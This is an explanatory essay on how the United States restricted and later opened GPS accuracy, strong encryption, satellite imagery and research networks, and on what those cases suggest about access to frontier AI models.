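# When restricted dual-use technologies were opened to the public, and whether advanced AI could follow

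## What it means to restrict a technology and later open it

Governments have several times reserved a useful technology, or its best version, for their own armed forces, agencies and approved partners, and later let the public use it. The United States did so with accurate satellite positioning, strong encryption, sharp satellite images and the networks that grew into the internet. Something comparable began with artificial intelligence (AI) in 2026, when the US government and the leading developers limited some of the most capable models to selected users, then widened access to part of what they had withheld. If the most capable AI goes to a few users first, do these earlier cases give us reason to expect that everyone else will get it later?

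Four openings cannot settle that question by themselves, because the list includes only technologies whose restrictions ended. Uranium enrichment, for example, also has civilian uses, but governments still control it tightly. The four cases can show what restricting and opening a technology involve in practice, which differs a good deal from case to case.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, SpaceXAI's Grok and Google's Gemini as current examples. People normally use such a model over the internet, while it runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can run it without the developer.

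### Dual-use technology and opening

"Dual-use" is a standard term in export law. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, a summary of European Union rules, applies it to items, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes. BIS's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, a page of the US export regulations, covers more kinds of harm, describing items that have civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, warfare or weapons of mass destruction. Discussions of AI use the term more broadly still, to include harmful uses that aren't military. For example, a model that finds security holes in software helps both owners who want to fix them and thieves who want to exploit them. In this broad sense, a dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, or both helpful and harmful ones.

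Opening is a lasting expansion of who may use a restricted technology, or how much of it they may use. In 1998, the US government let firms export moderately strong encryption to almost any country after a single review, but exports of the strongest products still depended on who was buying. This was a partial opening because foreign customers could get stronger encryption than before, but many still could not get the strongest.

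AI adds a further complication because the best model keeps changing. The public might get today's restricted model two years from now, when the few who already have it may have moved on to something stronger. Whether this counts as the public getting the technology later depends on what people want it for. Waiting does little harm to someone who wants a patient tutor, but it may do a lot to a bank whose attackers have a newer model. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly argue that much of the routine work in national cyber defence does not need a frontier model, but that a trailing capability is "a floor, not parity". Satellite positioning did not have this problem, because once the government stopped degrading the civilian signal, ordinary receivers could in theory match the accuracy of military ones under normal conditions.

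### Four ways to restrict

The US military restricted the Global Positioning System (GPS) by degrading its public signal. GPS satellites broadcast signals that a receiver uses to work out its position, and anybody could buy a receiver. Through the 1990s, however, the civilian signal carried a deliberate error, called selective availability, which limited horizontal accuracy to about 100 metres 95% of the time. Only the President could order a change from this peacetime level, and he might have ordered a larger error in a crisis. This kind of restriction needs no licences and no knowledge of who the users are, and the restrictor can change the quality of the service within minutes. But the error applied to the whole world at once, so the military could not use it against an enemy's region without also affecting civilian users elsewhere. When the error ended, a few minutes after midnight Washington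 time on 2 May 2000, existing receivers became accurate to roughly 10 to 20 metres without modification.

Encryption, the scrambling of data so that only someone with the right key can read it, was controlled differently. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, a briefing for the US Congress that runs to January 2001, no statute limited the use of encryption inside the United States, but firms needed a licence to sell it abroad. The State Department decided whether to grant licences, with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for communications intelligence. Its general policy was to allow the export of commercial products with keys 40 binary digits (bits) long.

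Each added bit doubles the work of trying every key, so a small increase in key length makes a message much harder to break. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. A machine that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key, and more than a trillion times the age of the universe for a 128-bit key. The licensing officials were therefore deciding, in effect, whether a determined government could read a foreign customer's messages.

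An export control lets a government decide, before a sale, which products may go to which types of buyer, but gives it very little control afterwards. It can also have effects inside the country that imposes it. US regulations treated disclosing encryption software to a foreign person as an export wherever it took place, so a researcher could in principle break them at a conference in the United States. Manufacturers also complained that developing separate products for the home and foreign markets was impractical.

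The US government restricted satellite images by licensing operators and capping image quality. Under the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, a company under US jurisdiction needs a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, to run a private imaging satellite. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) gives an example of the old limits, under which licensed radar satellites could not produce images finer than half a metre. Officials from several agencies set such conditions without public comment, and only the government and licensees knew them. Operators also had to obey limited-operations directives, informally called "shutter control", which restrict what a satellite may collect or distribute. The government therefore has continuing authority over a small number of known companies (51 of them, with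 73 licences, in 2020) and does not need to regulate their customers.

The research networks that preceded the public internet restricted who could connect and for what purpose. The Defense Department's ARPANET admitted mainly sites that did research for the government. Its civilian successor, the National Science Foundation's (NSF) backbone network NSFNET, had an acceptable use policy, which is a statement of the kinds of traffic a network may carry (National Academies Press glossary). *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, a posting to an internet mailing list, quotes the 1988 policy, which required traffic to support "scientific research and other scholarly activities". An interim policy of June 1990 changed the purpose to research and education. By February 1992 the NSF's Stephen Wolff was announcing another version, reposted by Partan (1992).

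The June 1992 version (NSFNET, 1992) admitted the research arms of for-profit firms if they were engaged in open scholarly communication. It also let American academics correspond with foreign colleagues if the foreign network gave US researchers reciprocal access. Otherwise, it stated that "use for other purposes is not acceptable."

A limit on what a technology may be used for is the hardest of these restrictions to enforce, because a research file and an invoice look much alike as network traffic. It also covers only the restrictor's own property. The NSF could refuse commercial traffic on the backbone it paid for, but it did not set the internal policies of the regional networks connected to it.

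### Services and copies

These four restrictions also differ in whether the government could have reversed the decision to lift them. A GPS signal is a service that someone has to keep providing, and the provider can stop or degrade it. Users can copy an encryption program, and officials cannot recall the copies once they are in circulation.

An opened service can stay reversible for years, as GPS did. After May 2000 the satellites could still have added the error. The US government said it had no intention of doing so, and repeated the assurance within days of the attacks of September 11, 2001. Users depended on the government's word for seven years, until it announced in September 2007 that the next generation of satellites would lack the feature.

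Satellite images fall between the two. The government licenses satellite operators and can use shutter control to stop them from supplying new images, but shutter control does not affect copies already sold.

In AI, the word "release" can refer to either side of this difference. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines model release as making a trained model available for others to use, study, modify or build into their own systems, which covers both access to a hosted model and a download of its weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats access as a spectrum, from systems that a company reserves for internal use, through hosted access, to the publication of weights, data and code together. The sharp break in this spectrum comes when people can download the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI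 Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke a user's access and withdraw the model. The developer loses all of these powers over any copy of the weights that someone has downloaded. The new holder can retrain the model, remove its safety mechanisms and pass the result on without the developer's cooperation or knowledge.

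Toh and Jain conclude that developers should never publish frontier weights and that regulators should instead sort users into tiers of access. Their list of the powers developers lose by publishing stands even if one rejects that conclusion. But the list doesn't show how much those powers are worth, which depends on how well developers use them and on whether an equivalent model can already be downloaded elsewhere.

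A hosted service can be withdrawn after it is opened, which is a risk for the people who rely on it. Export controls had traditionally applied to machines and blueprints, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, but the US directive of June 2026 restricted access to a running service, and Anthropic switched off two models for every user because it could not quickly separate foreign customers from American ones. A cautious government or company can therefore open a hosted model at little risk, since it can end access if things go badly, but it cannot take back published weights. Users might reasonably trust only published weights for the same reason.

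People can have a copy of a technology and still be unable to use it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) traces the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Hosted access began on the day of the announcement in July 2026, and the weights followed eleven days later. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, so most people can download the model but are far from able to use it. The delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights has varied widely. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it, while later developers have often published weights on the day of the announcement. The paper proposes recording four dates for each model: its announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of the weights, and the point at which a particular kind of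 user can run it. People may disagree about when a model became available because they are counting different dates.

### What the restrictor keeps

If a technology were fully opened, no group would keep a better version and no official would keep special powers over the public one. None of the four government restrictions ended that completely, though the opening of the research networks came close, and the privileges that remained took different forms.

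GPS still has two restrictions, though drivers don't notice them in peacetime. The first is that a better service is reserved for authorised users. The Department of Defense's *Global Positioning System Precise Positioning Service Performance Standard* (2007), published seven years after the civilian signal improved, sets out the performance these users can expect from a separate signal. The second is the United States' power to deny GPS signals in a single region when its security is under threat. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), which announced the end of the deliberate error in the civilian signal, President Clinton said the country had demonstrated this ability.

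The restrictions that remained on encryption exports depended on who the buyer was and where. Under the rules of 2000, US firms could export products of any key length to most customers after a technical review, but not to seven countries that the United States counted as sponsors of terrorism. Exporters also had to report many foreign sales of products with keys above 64 bits. By the end of that year, exports were almost fully open to buyers in France but still closed to buyers in the seven countries.

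The remainder for imagery shifts as the market does. When the Commerce Department announced the 2020 rules, it said that they would remove most operating limits, including those on resolution, and would bar the government from adding conditions once it had issued a licence. Licensing itself continues. NOAA now sorts satellites into tiers according to whether anyone else can supply substantially the same data:

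- Tier 1 systems, whose data buyers can already get from sources outside the department's control, such as foreign operators, do not have to obey shutter control.
- Tier 2 systems, which have only American competitors, do.
- Tier 3 systems, which can do something entirely new, must obey it too and may face extra temporary conditions. These normally last one year, with two possible extensions of a year each, and anything longer needs a request from the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State.

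A satellite can move from the second tier to the first when a foreign equivalent appears. eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems*, the continuously updated text of the regulations, still contained the 2020 rules in August 2026.

| Technology | Restriction | Who held it | Approximate start | Main steps of opening | What stayed restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Deliberate error in the civilian signal | US military, at a level under the President's authority | About 1990 | 1996: commitment to end the error by 2006. May 2000: error ends. 2007: decision to buy satellites without the feature | More protected service for authorised users; regional denial |
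| Strong encryption | Licence for export, with 40-bit keys as the usual limit | State Department, with NSA advice; Commerce Department for commercial products from late 1996 | Early Cold War | 1996: Commerce takes over. 1998: 56-bit keys to nearly all countries after review. January 2000: any key length to most users after review. October 2000: lighter rules for 23 countries | As of January 2001: reviews, reporting, a bar on seven countries, some sales to foreign governments |
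| Satellite imagery | Licence for the operator, limits on quality, shutter control | NOAA, with the Defense and State Departments | 1992 | 1992: law provides for private licences. 2020: most operating limits end | Licensing; shutter control for Tiers 2 and 3; temporary conditions for new capabilities |
| Research networks | Limits on who connects and for what purpose | Defense Department (ARPANET); NSF (NSFNET) | 1969 (ARPANET); 1988 (NSFNET policy) | 1990 and 1992: new wording of the policy. 1995: NSF retires its backbone and commercial carriers take over | Separate military networks |

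The time between restriction and opening varied widely in these cases. The GPS error lasted about ten years and ended overnight. The limits on imagery loosened over nearly three decades. For encryption, the wait was about half a century if counted from the first export restrictions in the early Cold War to the rules of 2000. But for much of that time there was little encryption on the market for private buyers, and IBM had a marketable commercial cipher only in 1974. Counted from then, the wait was about 26 years.

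## Replacing a general restriction with a narrower one: GPS

Selective availability, the deliberate error in the civilian GPS signal, was an awkward military measure because it degraded the signal for everyone who used it, including allies, and people with the right equipment could remove it. The US government ended it in May 2000, having developed a way to deny GPS to an enemy in one region. Officials, engineers and European observers have also offered other explanations, some better supported than others.

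### How the error worked

A GPS receiver finds its position by timing radio signals. Each satellite continually broadcasts a coded signal, along with the time and data about its orbit. The receiver generates a copy of the code and shifts it in time until it lines up with the code arriving from the satellite. The shift is the signal's travel time, which the receiver multiplies by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite.

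If a receiver had a perfect clock, its distances from three satellites would be enough to fix its position. But receivers have cheap clocks, and light covers about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a tiny clock error spoils every distance. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as a fourth unknown, alongside its three coordinates. Each satellite gives it one equation:

measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × receiver's clock error)

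Four unknowns need four equations, so a receiver needs signals from at least four satellites.

This method works only if the satellite's clock and its reported orbit are right, and selective availability falsified both. *GPS and the Limits of Control* (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026) describes how the system varied the timing of the signals in a pattern that looked random and misreported the satellites' positions. A timing error of 100 billionths of a second shifts a measured distance by 30 metres. The errors had to differ between satellites, because a receiver would have treated an error common to all of them as an error in its own clock and corrected for it. Authorised military receivers could subtract the errors.

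Porteous and Kaplan put the horizontal accuracy of the public service at 101.2 metres while the deliberate error was on, compared with 16.4 metres for the military service. Turning the error off made the public signal roughly ten times as accurate. Ramon Lopez reported in *Flight International* that testers driving around south-east England got fixes that were off by 13.8 metres on average and 32 metres at most.

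### How users cancelled it

Well before 2000, surveyors and others who needed high accuracy were getting around the error with a method called differential correction. It works because two nearby receivers have almost the same error when they use the same satellite.

Suppose engineers set up a receiving station at a precisely surveyed point in a harbour. From that position and the satellite's reported orbit, the station calculates that a satellite should be 21,300,000 metres away. Its receiver measures 21,300,045 metres, after allowing for its own clock. The satellite's signal is therefore giving distances 45 metres too long, and the station broadcasts this error by radio. A boat 20 kilometres away measures its distance from the satellite as 21,307,245 metres, subtracts 45, and gets 21,307,200. The station does the same for every satellite in view, so the boat can correct all its distances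 before calculating its position.

The timing part of the error cancels completely, because it is the same for every receiver. The error from the false orbit data cancels almost completely. If a satellite were 100 metres from its reported position, the effect on the station and the boat would differ slightly, because they are at different angles to the satellite. But with 20 kilometres between them and the satellite at least 20,000 kilometres away, the correction would be wrong by no more than about 10 centimetres. The atmosphere, the receivers and any delay in sending the correction add larger errors. Because the deliberate error kept changing, the station had to send new corrections constantly.

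Surveyors went further and used the radio wave that carries the code, which gave them positions to within centimetres. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted corrections nationwide so that aircraft could navigate by GPS, and in 1995 it awarded a $475 million contract for the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS). Ground stations at surveyed points would measure the errors, and satellites would broadcast the corrections. The FAA was now paying to remove an error that the Defense Department was deliberately adding. According to Weeden (2025), a space policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, the Defense Department regarded WAAS and similar systems as a threat to national security.

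These workarounds didn't help hikers or drivers with ordinary receivers, who still got the 100-metre service because differential correction needed a station within range and a receiver able to use its broadcasts. Selective availability therefore still hampered casual users after it had stopped hampering surveyors and, presumably, any foreign military willing to set up its own stations. However, an enemy's stations could have been attacked or jammed, so the deliberate error probably kept some value in wartime.

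### Civilian access and the promise of 1996

Many histories trace civilian GPS to September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into prohibited airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Two weeks later, the White House announced that civilian aircraft could use GPS once it became operational, which it expected in 1988.

Weeden shows that the Pentagon had planned for civilian access all along. The 1973 memorandum that set up the programme required the designers to consider civilian needs, and in 1981 the Defense Department announced a policy of civilian access. He found no record of a presidential directive that changed GPS policy after the loss of the airliner, and former officials could not recall any part of the programme that changed because of the announcement. He thinks the announcement still mattered because it made a little-known military system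 famous and probably speeded up plans for aviation. Officials also cited it for years when arguing for civilian users.

Civilians still had no promise of the system's full accuracy, and by the early 1990s this mattered to the military too. When the Gulf War began in 1991, US forces were severely short of military receivers. Porteous and Kaplan count only 550 of the portable type that troops used to navigate the desert. Soldiers turned to commercial receivers, reportedly asking their parents to post them, and taped them to their vehicles. By 1994 the US military was using tens of thousands of civilian sets. A military that depends on civilian receivers must either leave the error on and mislead some of its own troops, or switch it off and give the enemy the accurate signal as well.

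In 1994 the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton estimated that the error would reduce the market for GPS equipment over the following decade from $64 billion to $42 billion. Although this was a forecast for a very young industry, it gave the civilian agencies a figure to support their case.

The Clinton administration began a formal review in early 1995. Weeden's 2017 dissertation, *Case Study of the Interagency Process for Making Presidential Policy Decisions*, reconstructs the review from interviews and historical documents. Weeden found that the military and civilian agencies differed so much in outlook that analysis alone could hardly resolve their disagreement. They compromised on a policy that Clinton issued in March 1996. He committed to ending selective availability within ten years and to reviewing the need for it every year from 2000. In the meantime, the Defense Department was to develop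 other ways of preventing hostile use of GPS. The policy also created a board, chaired jointly by the Defense and Transportation Departments, to give civilian agencies a voice in running the system.

### Why the error ended in 2000

Few people expected the switch-off in the first year of reviews. Many observers had guessed it would come in 2003 or 2004, according to a July 2000 article in Aviation Today.

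The military said it now had a substitute for Selective Availability. Arthur Money, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for communications and intelligence, told reporters that his department had shown it could block GPS in a threatened area. According to Nextgov's *Clinton lifts GPS blinders* (2000), Money also said that the department would not agree to switching off Selective Availability until it had developed and tested such technology. This method, called regional denial, uses a transmitter in the war zone to jam the civilian signal there while the rest of the world goes on using it. GPS is easy to jam because its signals are extremely faint by the time they reach the ground. Bond (2000), in *The Significance of SA Off*, says that a five-watt jammer can overpower simple receivers up to 200 kilometres away.

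Money was defending his own department's decision, and outsiders couldn't check the secret work. But the timing supports him. The government had already said in 1996 that it would replace the error with other measures, so officials did not invent this reason in 2000 to justify a choice made on other grounds. Bond, a former head of the FAA, took the decision as evidence that jamming worked, because the agencies involved would not otherwise have left American troops to rely on it. His inference is reasonable, although he was speaking to an association that promoted Loran, a ground-based alternative to GPS, and so had an interest in stressing how easily GPS can be jammed.

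Clinton also cited threat assessments which concluded that ending the error would have "minimal impact on national security". He said he was following a recommendation that the Secretary of Defense had made in coordination with several other departments and the Director of Central Intelligence. A list of withheld documents from the Clinton Presidential Library (2026) supports part of this account. It includes a two-page memo of 26 April 2000 in which Defense Secretary William Cohen gave the President a recommendation on ending selective availability.

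Some in the military had thought the risk was greater. In the debates of the 1990s, a Navy official compared the difference between the two levels of accuracy to the difference between dropping a bomb somewhere in a football stadium and dropping it on the players' huddle. *Valuing Diffuse Global Public Goods from Satellite Constellations* (Ricanati, 2025) repeats that remark but also cites an unpublished analysis by Weeden, which found that GPS was already accurate enough for most weapons targeting. Both could be right, since an error of 100 metres matters much less when the target is an airfield than when it is a single building.

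Porteous and Kaplan give the spread of differential correction a large role in the government's decision to end selective availability, and differential correction must have lowered the value of the deliberate error. But it cannot explain the timing. The FAA had awarded its WAAS contract in 1995, yet the Defense Department kept the error on for another five years and insisted on a substitute before ending it. The department evidently thought that selective availability still protected something.

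Porteous and Kaplan also argue that the Pentagon gained politically. Military budgets were flat or falling after the Cold War, and the promise of better civilian service helped justify an expensive modernisation of GPS. They cite a 1997 agreement under which a second civilian signal would have to wait until a new military capability was working. This shows that the Defense and Transportation Departments were bargaining over the extra signal, not the deliberate error. M-code, the new military signal that came out of the modernisation, could not have been the substitute in 2000, since Weeden describes it as still in development in late 2001, when the Pentagon was objecting to European signal plans.

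Porteous and Kaplan attribute the whole outcome to the speed of American innovation. That covers both the civilian engineers who undermined the error and the military engineers who replaced it, although the two groups worked for opposing sides in the dispute. Civilian engineers and companies made the restriction harder to keep, and in 1996 the government agreed to end it. The Defense Department dropped its objection once its own engineers could offer an alternative.

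Europe's plans for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, may explain why the switch-off came so early in the ten-year period. The European Union had approved the project's definition phase in July 1999. Gleason (2009), in *Galileo*, records that some observers, especially in Europe, suspected the Americans of trying to undermine the case for a competitor. Ricanati, drawing on Weeden's dissertation, reports that people familiar with the decision said European plans were part of the motive. This is better evidence than a rival's suspicions, but it is third-hand and doesn't show how much those plans mattered. Gleason also notes that the 1996 policy had already set 2000 as the year of the first review.

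Galileo more convincingly explains why the United States hurried to end the error than why it ended it at all. The United States had blocked earlier European proposals for a shared or international system while keeping selective availability in place, so the wish to avoid a competitor was not enough by itself to end it.

Other theories have less support. Some people thought Washington wanted to influence a conference on radio frequencies that opened in Istanbul a week after the announcement. Gleason rejects this because the Europeans already agreed with the United States about protecting the frequencies that satellite navigation needs. Others thought the announcement was meant to help Vice President Al Gore's presidential campaign, but Aviation Today offered no evidence beyond internet speculation.

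The GPS case therefore suggests that a restricted technology can be opened when the restrictor gains a narrower tool that protects most of what the general restriction protected. Jamming was narrower than selective availability because the military could confine it to one area for the length of a conflict. It protected less because a jammer works only where someone has put one, whereas selective availability added error worldwide at all times and so also hindered attackers who struck where nobody expected them.

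Meeting this condition did not guarantee that the error would end. The President had already promised to end it, and companies and aviation authorities were pressing for the change. Without that pressure, the Defense Department could have kept both the error and the jammers. It is harder to say whether AI developers have any comparable tool, partly because a jammer only has to overpower a faint signal, while a tool for restricting AI might have to judge what a user intends.

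### What the public gained

During the 1990s, neither side could say what an accurate civilian signal was worth. Ricanati quotes a Defense Department employee who complained in 1996 that nobody could assign specific costs and benefits to GPS. Ricanati's paper estimates one small part of the benefit, the time US airline passengers saved once pilots could follow their planned routes more accurately.

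Ricanati used government records of about 11 million domestic flights in 1999 and 2000. For each flight, he subtracted the departure delay from the arrival delay to find the time lost or made up on the way. He then used difference-in-differences to compare how this figure changed after 2 May 2000 with how it changed after the same date in 1999, and found a relative improvement of 0.617 minutes per flight in 2000. He multiplied this by the 624 million passengers who flew in the following year and by $28.60, the government's estimate of the value of an hour of a traveller's time, to get $183 million. When he let the effect vary with flight length and the months since the switch-off, the total rose to $268 million in 2000 dollars, with a range of $223 million to $334 million depending on the value of an hour.

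The study's weak point is its control group. The error ended everywhere at once, so no flights went without the improved signal during the same months, and Ricanati used the previous year's flights instead. Anything else that changed between the two years can therefore look like an effect of GPS, and his results show that such changes were large. In the main comparison, more than half of the 0.617 minutes comes from flights doing worse in the first four months of 2000, before the switch-off, than in the same months of 1999. When he compared only April and May, flights in April 2000 were already doing about a minute better than a year earlier with the error still on, a bigger difference than the effect he was trying to measure.

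He also had to assume that airliners used GPS and benefited from the change immediately. Aviation Today wrote at the time that most users would not notice much difference in day-to-day operations. FAA officials cautioned that the improved signal was still not accurate enough for precision landings.

Ricanati presents $268 million as a minimum because it leaves out GPS users other than air passengers. The total public benefit was probably larger, but his estimate for air passengers could easily be too high. Some of the other gains are more credible, though harder to value in money. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), a fact sheet issued with the announcement, reported more than four million GPS users, whose existing equipment became more accurate overnight. On 3 May someone hid the first geocache, a container that other people find from its published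 coordinates, which would have been difficult with a 100-metre error. Weeden cites an estimate that GPS had brought the United States $1.4 trillion in economic benefits by 2017, but that figure covers the whole system, including its timing signals, not just the removal of the deliberate error.

### What the military kept

The military never opened its own signal. The public code repeats every thousandth of a second and has only about a thousand possible positions, so any receiver can try them all almost instantly. The military encrypts its own code, which repeats once a week and has roughly six trillion possible positions. A station at a precisely surveyed location can measure the error in a signal it receives, but it cannot use that measurement to recover a code it does not have. Porteous and Kaplan conclude that encryption, which withheld the better service, held up much better than selective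 availability, which only degraded the public one.

When the military replaced the worldwide error with regional jamming, it risked disrupting its own use of GPS. The civilian and military codes shared the same central frequency, so a jammer strong enough to stop an enemy using one could also disturb American forces using the other. M-code deals with this by putting most of its power on either side of that frequency. It required new satellites, receivers and control software, and Porteous and Kaplan report that the ground control programme alone had cost $6.3 billion when the Space Force cancelled it in April 2026. Regional jamming was good enough to justify ending the error in 2000, but making it work smoothly alongside the military's own use of GPS has taken decades.

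Some restrictions on equipment also remain. Weeden notes that US export controls limit the sale of commercial receivers with well-known protections against jamming and false signals, and civilian receivers have built-in limits.

The government also kept the ability to bring the error back for years after the switch-off. Industry groups objected in 2000 that the makers of systems such as WAAS would still have to include complicated software to correct an error that no longer existed, and would struggle to test that software. In 2007 the President accepted the Defense Department's recommendation to stop buying satellites with this feature, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary*, although satellites already in orbit kept it.

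The decision did not fully restore trust. Goward (2018), in *Specter of Selective Availability Still Lingers*, reports that NASA officials at a meeting in Cairo pointed out that the newest satellites lacked the feature, but this seemed to do little to ease people's worries. In Europe, SpaceNews reports, the possibility that Washington could arbitrarily shut off GPS had been a political argument for Galileo since the mid-1990s. That argument still applied after the error ended, because the United States still controlled the satellites, and the European Union approved Galileo's development phase in March 2002.

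Regional denial has had drawbacks for civilians too. Weeden argues that because the Defense Department wanted to be able to jam civilian signals, it had less reason to protect them. American officials also tended to assume that only the United States could jam signals effectively. By 2024, interference with satellite navigation was affecting more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly around the Middle East, the Black Sea and Russia, according to a flight operations group that Weeden cites.

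## Controls weakened by copying, publication and lawsuits: strong encryption

The US government could decide by itself when to stop degrading the GPS signal, because only American satellites could send it. Encryption was harder to control because a cipher is a set of instructions for scrambling data, and anyone who has them can write a program from them or copy someone else's. Between 1996 and 2000 the government gave up most of its controls on encryption exports, dropping the last of these over the objections of its own police and intelligence agencies.

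### Why encryption counted as a weapon

Until the 1970s, the most advanced American cryptography was secret and mostly served soldiers, diplomats and spies, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Western governments treated cryptography as military equipment and restricted its export through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), a Cold War body of 17 countries that tried to keep weapons from the Soviet bloc and China. In the United States, the State Department's Munitions List covered nearly all encryption.

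The listing gave officials wide powers. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts could not review a decision to put a product on the list. The State Department also did not have to consider whether buyers could get an equivalent product from suppliers outside American control ("foreign availability"). The Commerce Department, which licensed ordinary civilian exports, normally had to.

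Officials feared that good American encryption sold abroad would make it harder to keep reading foreign messages, so they set a 40-bit limit on general exports, with exceptions for banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms. Companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Lotus sold "export-grade" versions abroad, with weaker encryption or none. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history written to argue against new limits on encryption, cites the journalist Steven Levy's description of these products as keeping out casual intruders but not the government.

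### How long a key lasts

Whether someone can read an encrypted message by trying every key depends on the number of keys and the speed of the machine. The best-known test of this involved the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key that the US government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data.

The length of that key was already controversial. IBM had designed the original cipher with a 128-bit key and shortened the key after discussions with the NSA, so critics suspected that the agency wanted a cipher it could break. The National Research Council agreed that the shorter key clearly weakened the cipher. But other changes the NSA suggested seem to have strengthened it against a type of attack that few people knew about at the time.

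Cryptographers had long argued that a machine could search all the 56-bit DES keys, but nobody had built one publicly. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, did so for less than $250,000. It said it wanted to disprove official claims that such a search would take months on networks costing millions. The machine's custom chips decrypted a test message with one key after another. If a result looked like ordinary text, a PC checked that key more strictly. *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed*, Rambus' account of the project, gives the speed as 90 billion keys per second.

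For a key of *n* bits, the time to try them all is:

time in seconds = 2ⁿ ÷ 90,000,000,000

A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, so the machine needed about 9.3 days to try them all. On average it would find the right key halfway through, after about 4.6 days. *The Current State of DES* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998) gives 4.5 days. The machine won a public code-breaking contest in 56 hours because the key happened to turn up after about a quarter of the search.

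| Key length | Number of possible keys | Time to try them all at 90 billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | 9.3 days |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 340 trillion trillion trillion | 120 billion billion years |

A small non-profit could therefore have broken the standard export product in seconds. Even without special chips, someone had broken a 40-bit key in three and a half hours in January 1997. A 64-bit key was out of reach for a single EFF machine, but 256 of them could have tried every key in 9.3 days. At the price of the first machine they would have cost $64 million, which a large government could afford, and they would probably have cost much less, because most of the money for the first had gone on design. Searching all 128-bit keys in the same time would take almost five thousand billion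 billion machines, which is beyond any government.

EFF published the design of its machine in a book, which it sold only on paper because posting the same information online might have been a crime under the export rules.

### Published methods and copied programs

Cryptography began to spread beyond governments in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. In a public-key system, each person has two linked keys, one to publish and one to keep private. Anyone can scramble a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can unscramble it, so people who have never met can write to each other securely. In 1977, three mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology turned the idea into a working system called RSA,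 after their initials.

The NSA tried to slow this research. One of its employees unofficially warned an engineering society that a talk by Hellman's group at Stanford could break export law, but the researchers consulted the university's lawyers and went ahead. The agency also got a secrecy order placed on a Wisconsin professor's patent application, but the order was later lifted. From 1980, researchers could voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency asked for few changes, and the National Research Council saw no lasting harm to research. In effect, the government had stopped trying to keep the methods secret, though it could still control products.

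In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let ordinary people use public-key encryption for their files and email. He and others uploaded it only to American sites, but foreign users soon had copies, which prosecuting him could not have retrieved. The Justice Department investigated him for three years for possible export violations and closed the case in 1996 without charging him.

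The controls also became hard to explain. In 1994 an engineer named Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export a textbook, *Applied Cryptography*, and a floppy disk containing the source code printed in it. (Source code is the form of a program that people write and read.) The department said the book could be exported freely but the disk was a munition. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a set of Commerce Department rules, kept this distinction but left open the option of controlling printed code that a scanner could read.

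Treating a disk differently from a book had some logic, since only the disk was ready to use. That mattered to a casual user, but a foreign government or company that wanted the cipher could pay someone to type it in from the book.

### Giving the government a spare key

Officials also looked for a narrower restriction, as the Defense Department did with GPS. Under key escrow, the public would get strong encryption, but a third party would keep a copy of each key so that police and intelligence agencies with legal authority could read particular messages.

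The first plan was the Clipper chip, which the White House announced in April 1993, a few months after AT&T said it would sell an encrypted telephone. Each chip had its own key, which the government would split between the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury Department. During a call, the chip would send extra data that let officials identify and recover the key protecting the conversation. Investigators with legal authority could then ask the two agencies for their halves of the chip's key.

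Clipper was voluntary, but the government promised to buy large numbers of the devices, hoping the market would follow. Its cipher was secret, but a panel of outside experts examined it and thought it was strong. They estimated that 36 years would pass before breaking it by trying every key cost as little as breaking DES did then.

The public did not trust the government to hold the keys. Of 320 comments on the proposal, only two were positive. Companies worried about depending on a single supplier, and Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that sophisticated criminals would use the one system whose keys the government held. In mid-1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could defeat the government's access mechanism by trial and error and still use the strong cipher.

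The administration then proposed that approved private companies hold the keys. In May 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, warned against aggressively promoting key escrow because it was unproven. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the council recommended gradually relaxing export controls without eliminating them, and opposed any law against making, selling or using encryption inside the United States. It also concluded that the public could debate the policy adequately without classified information, which weakened the officials' claim that outsiders could not judge it.

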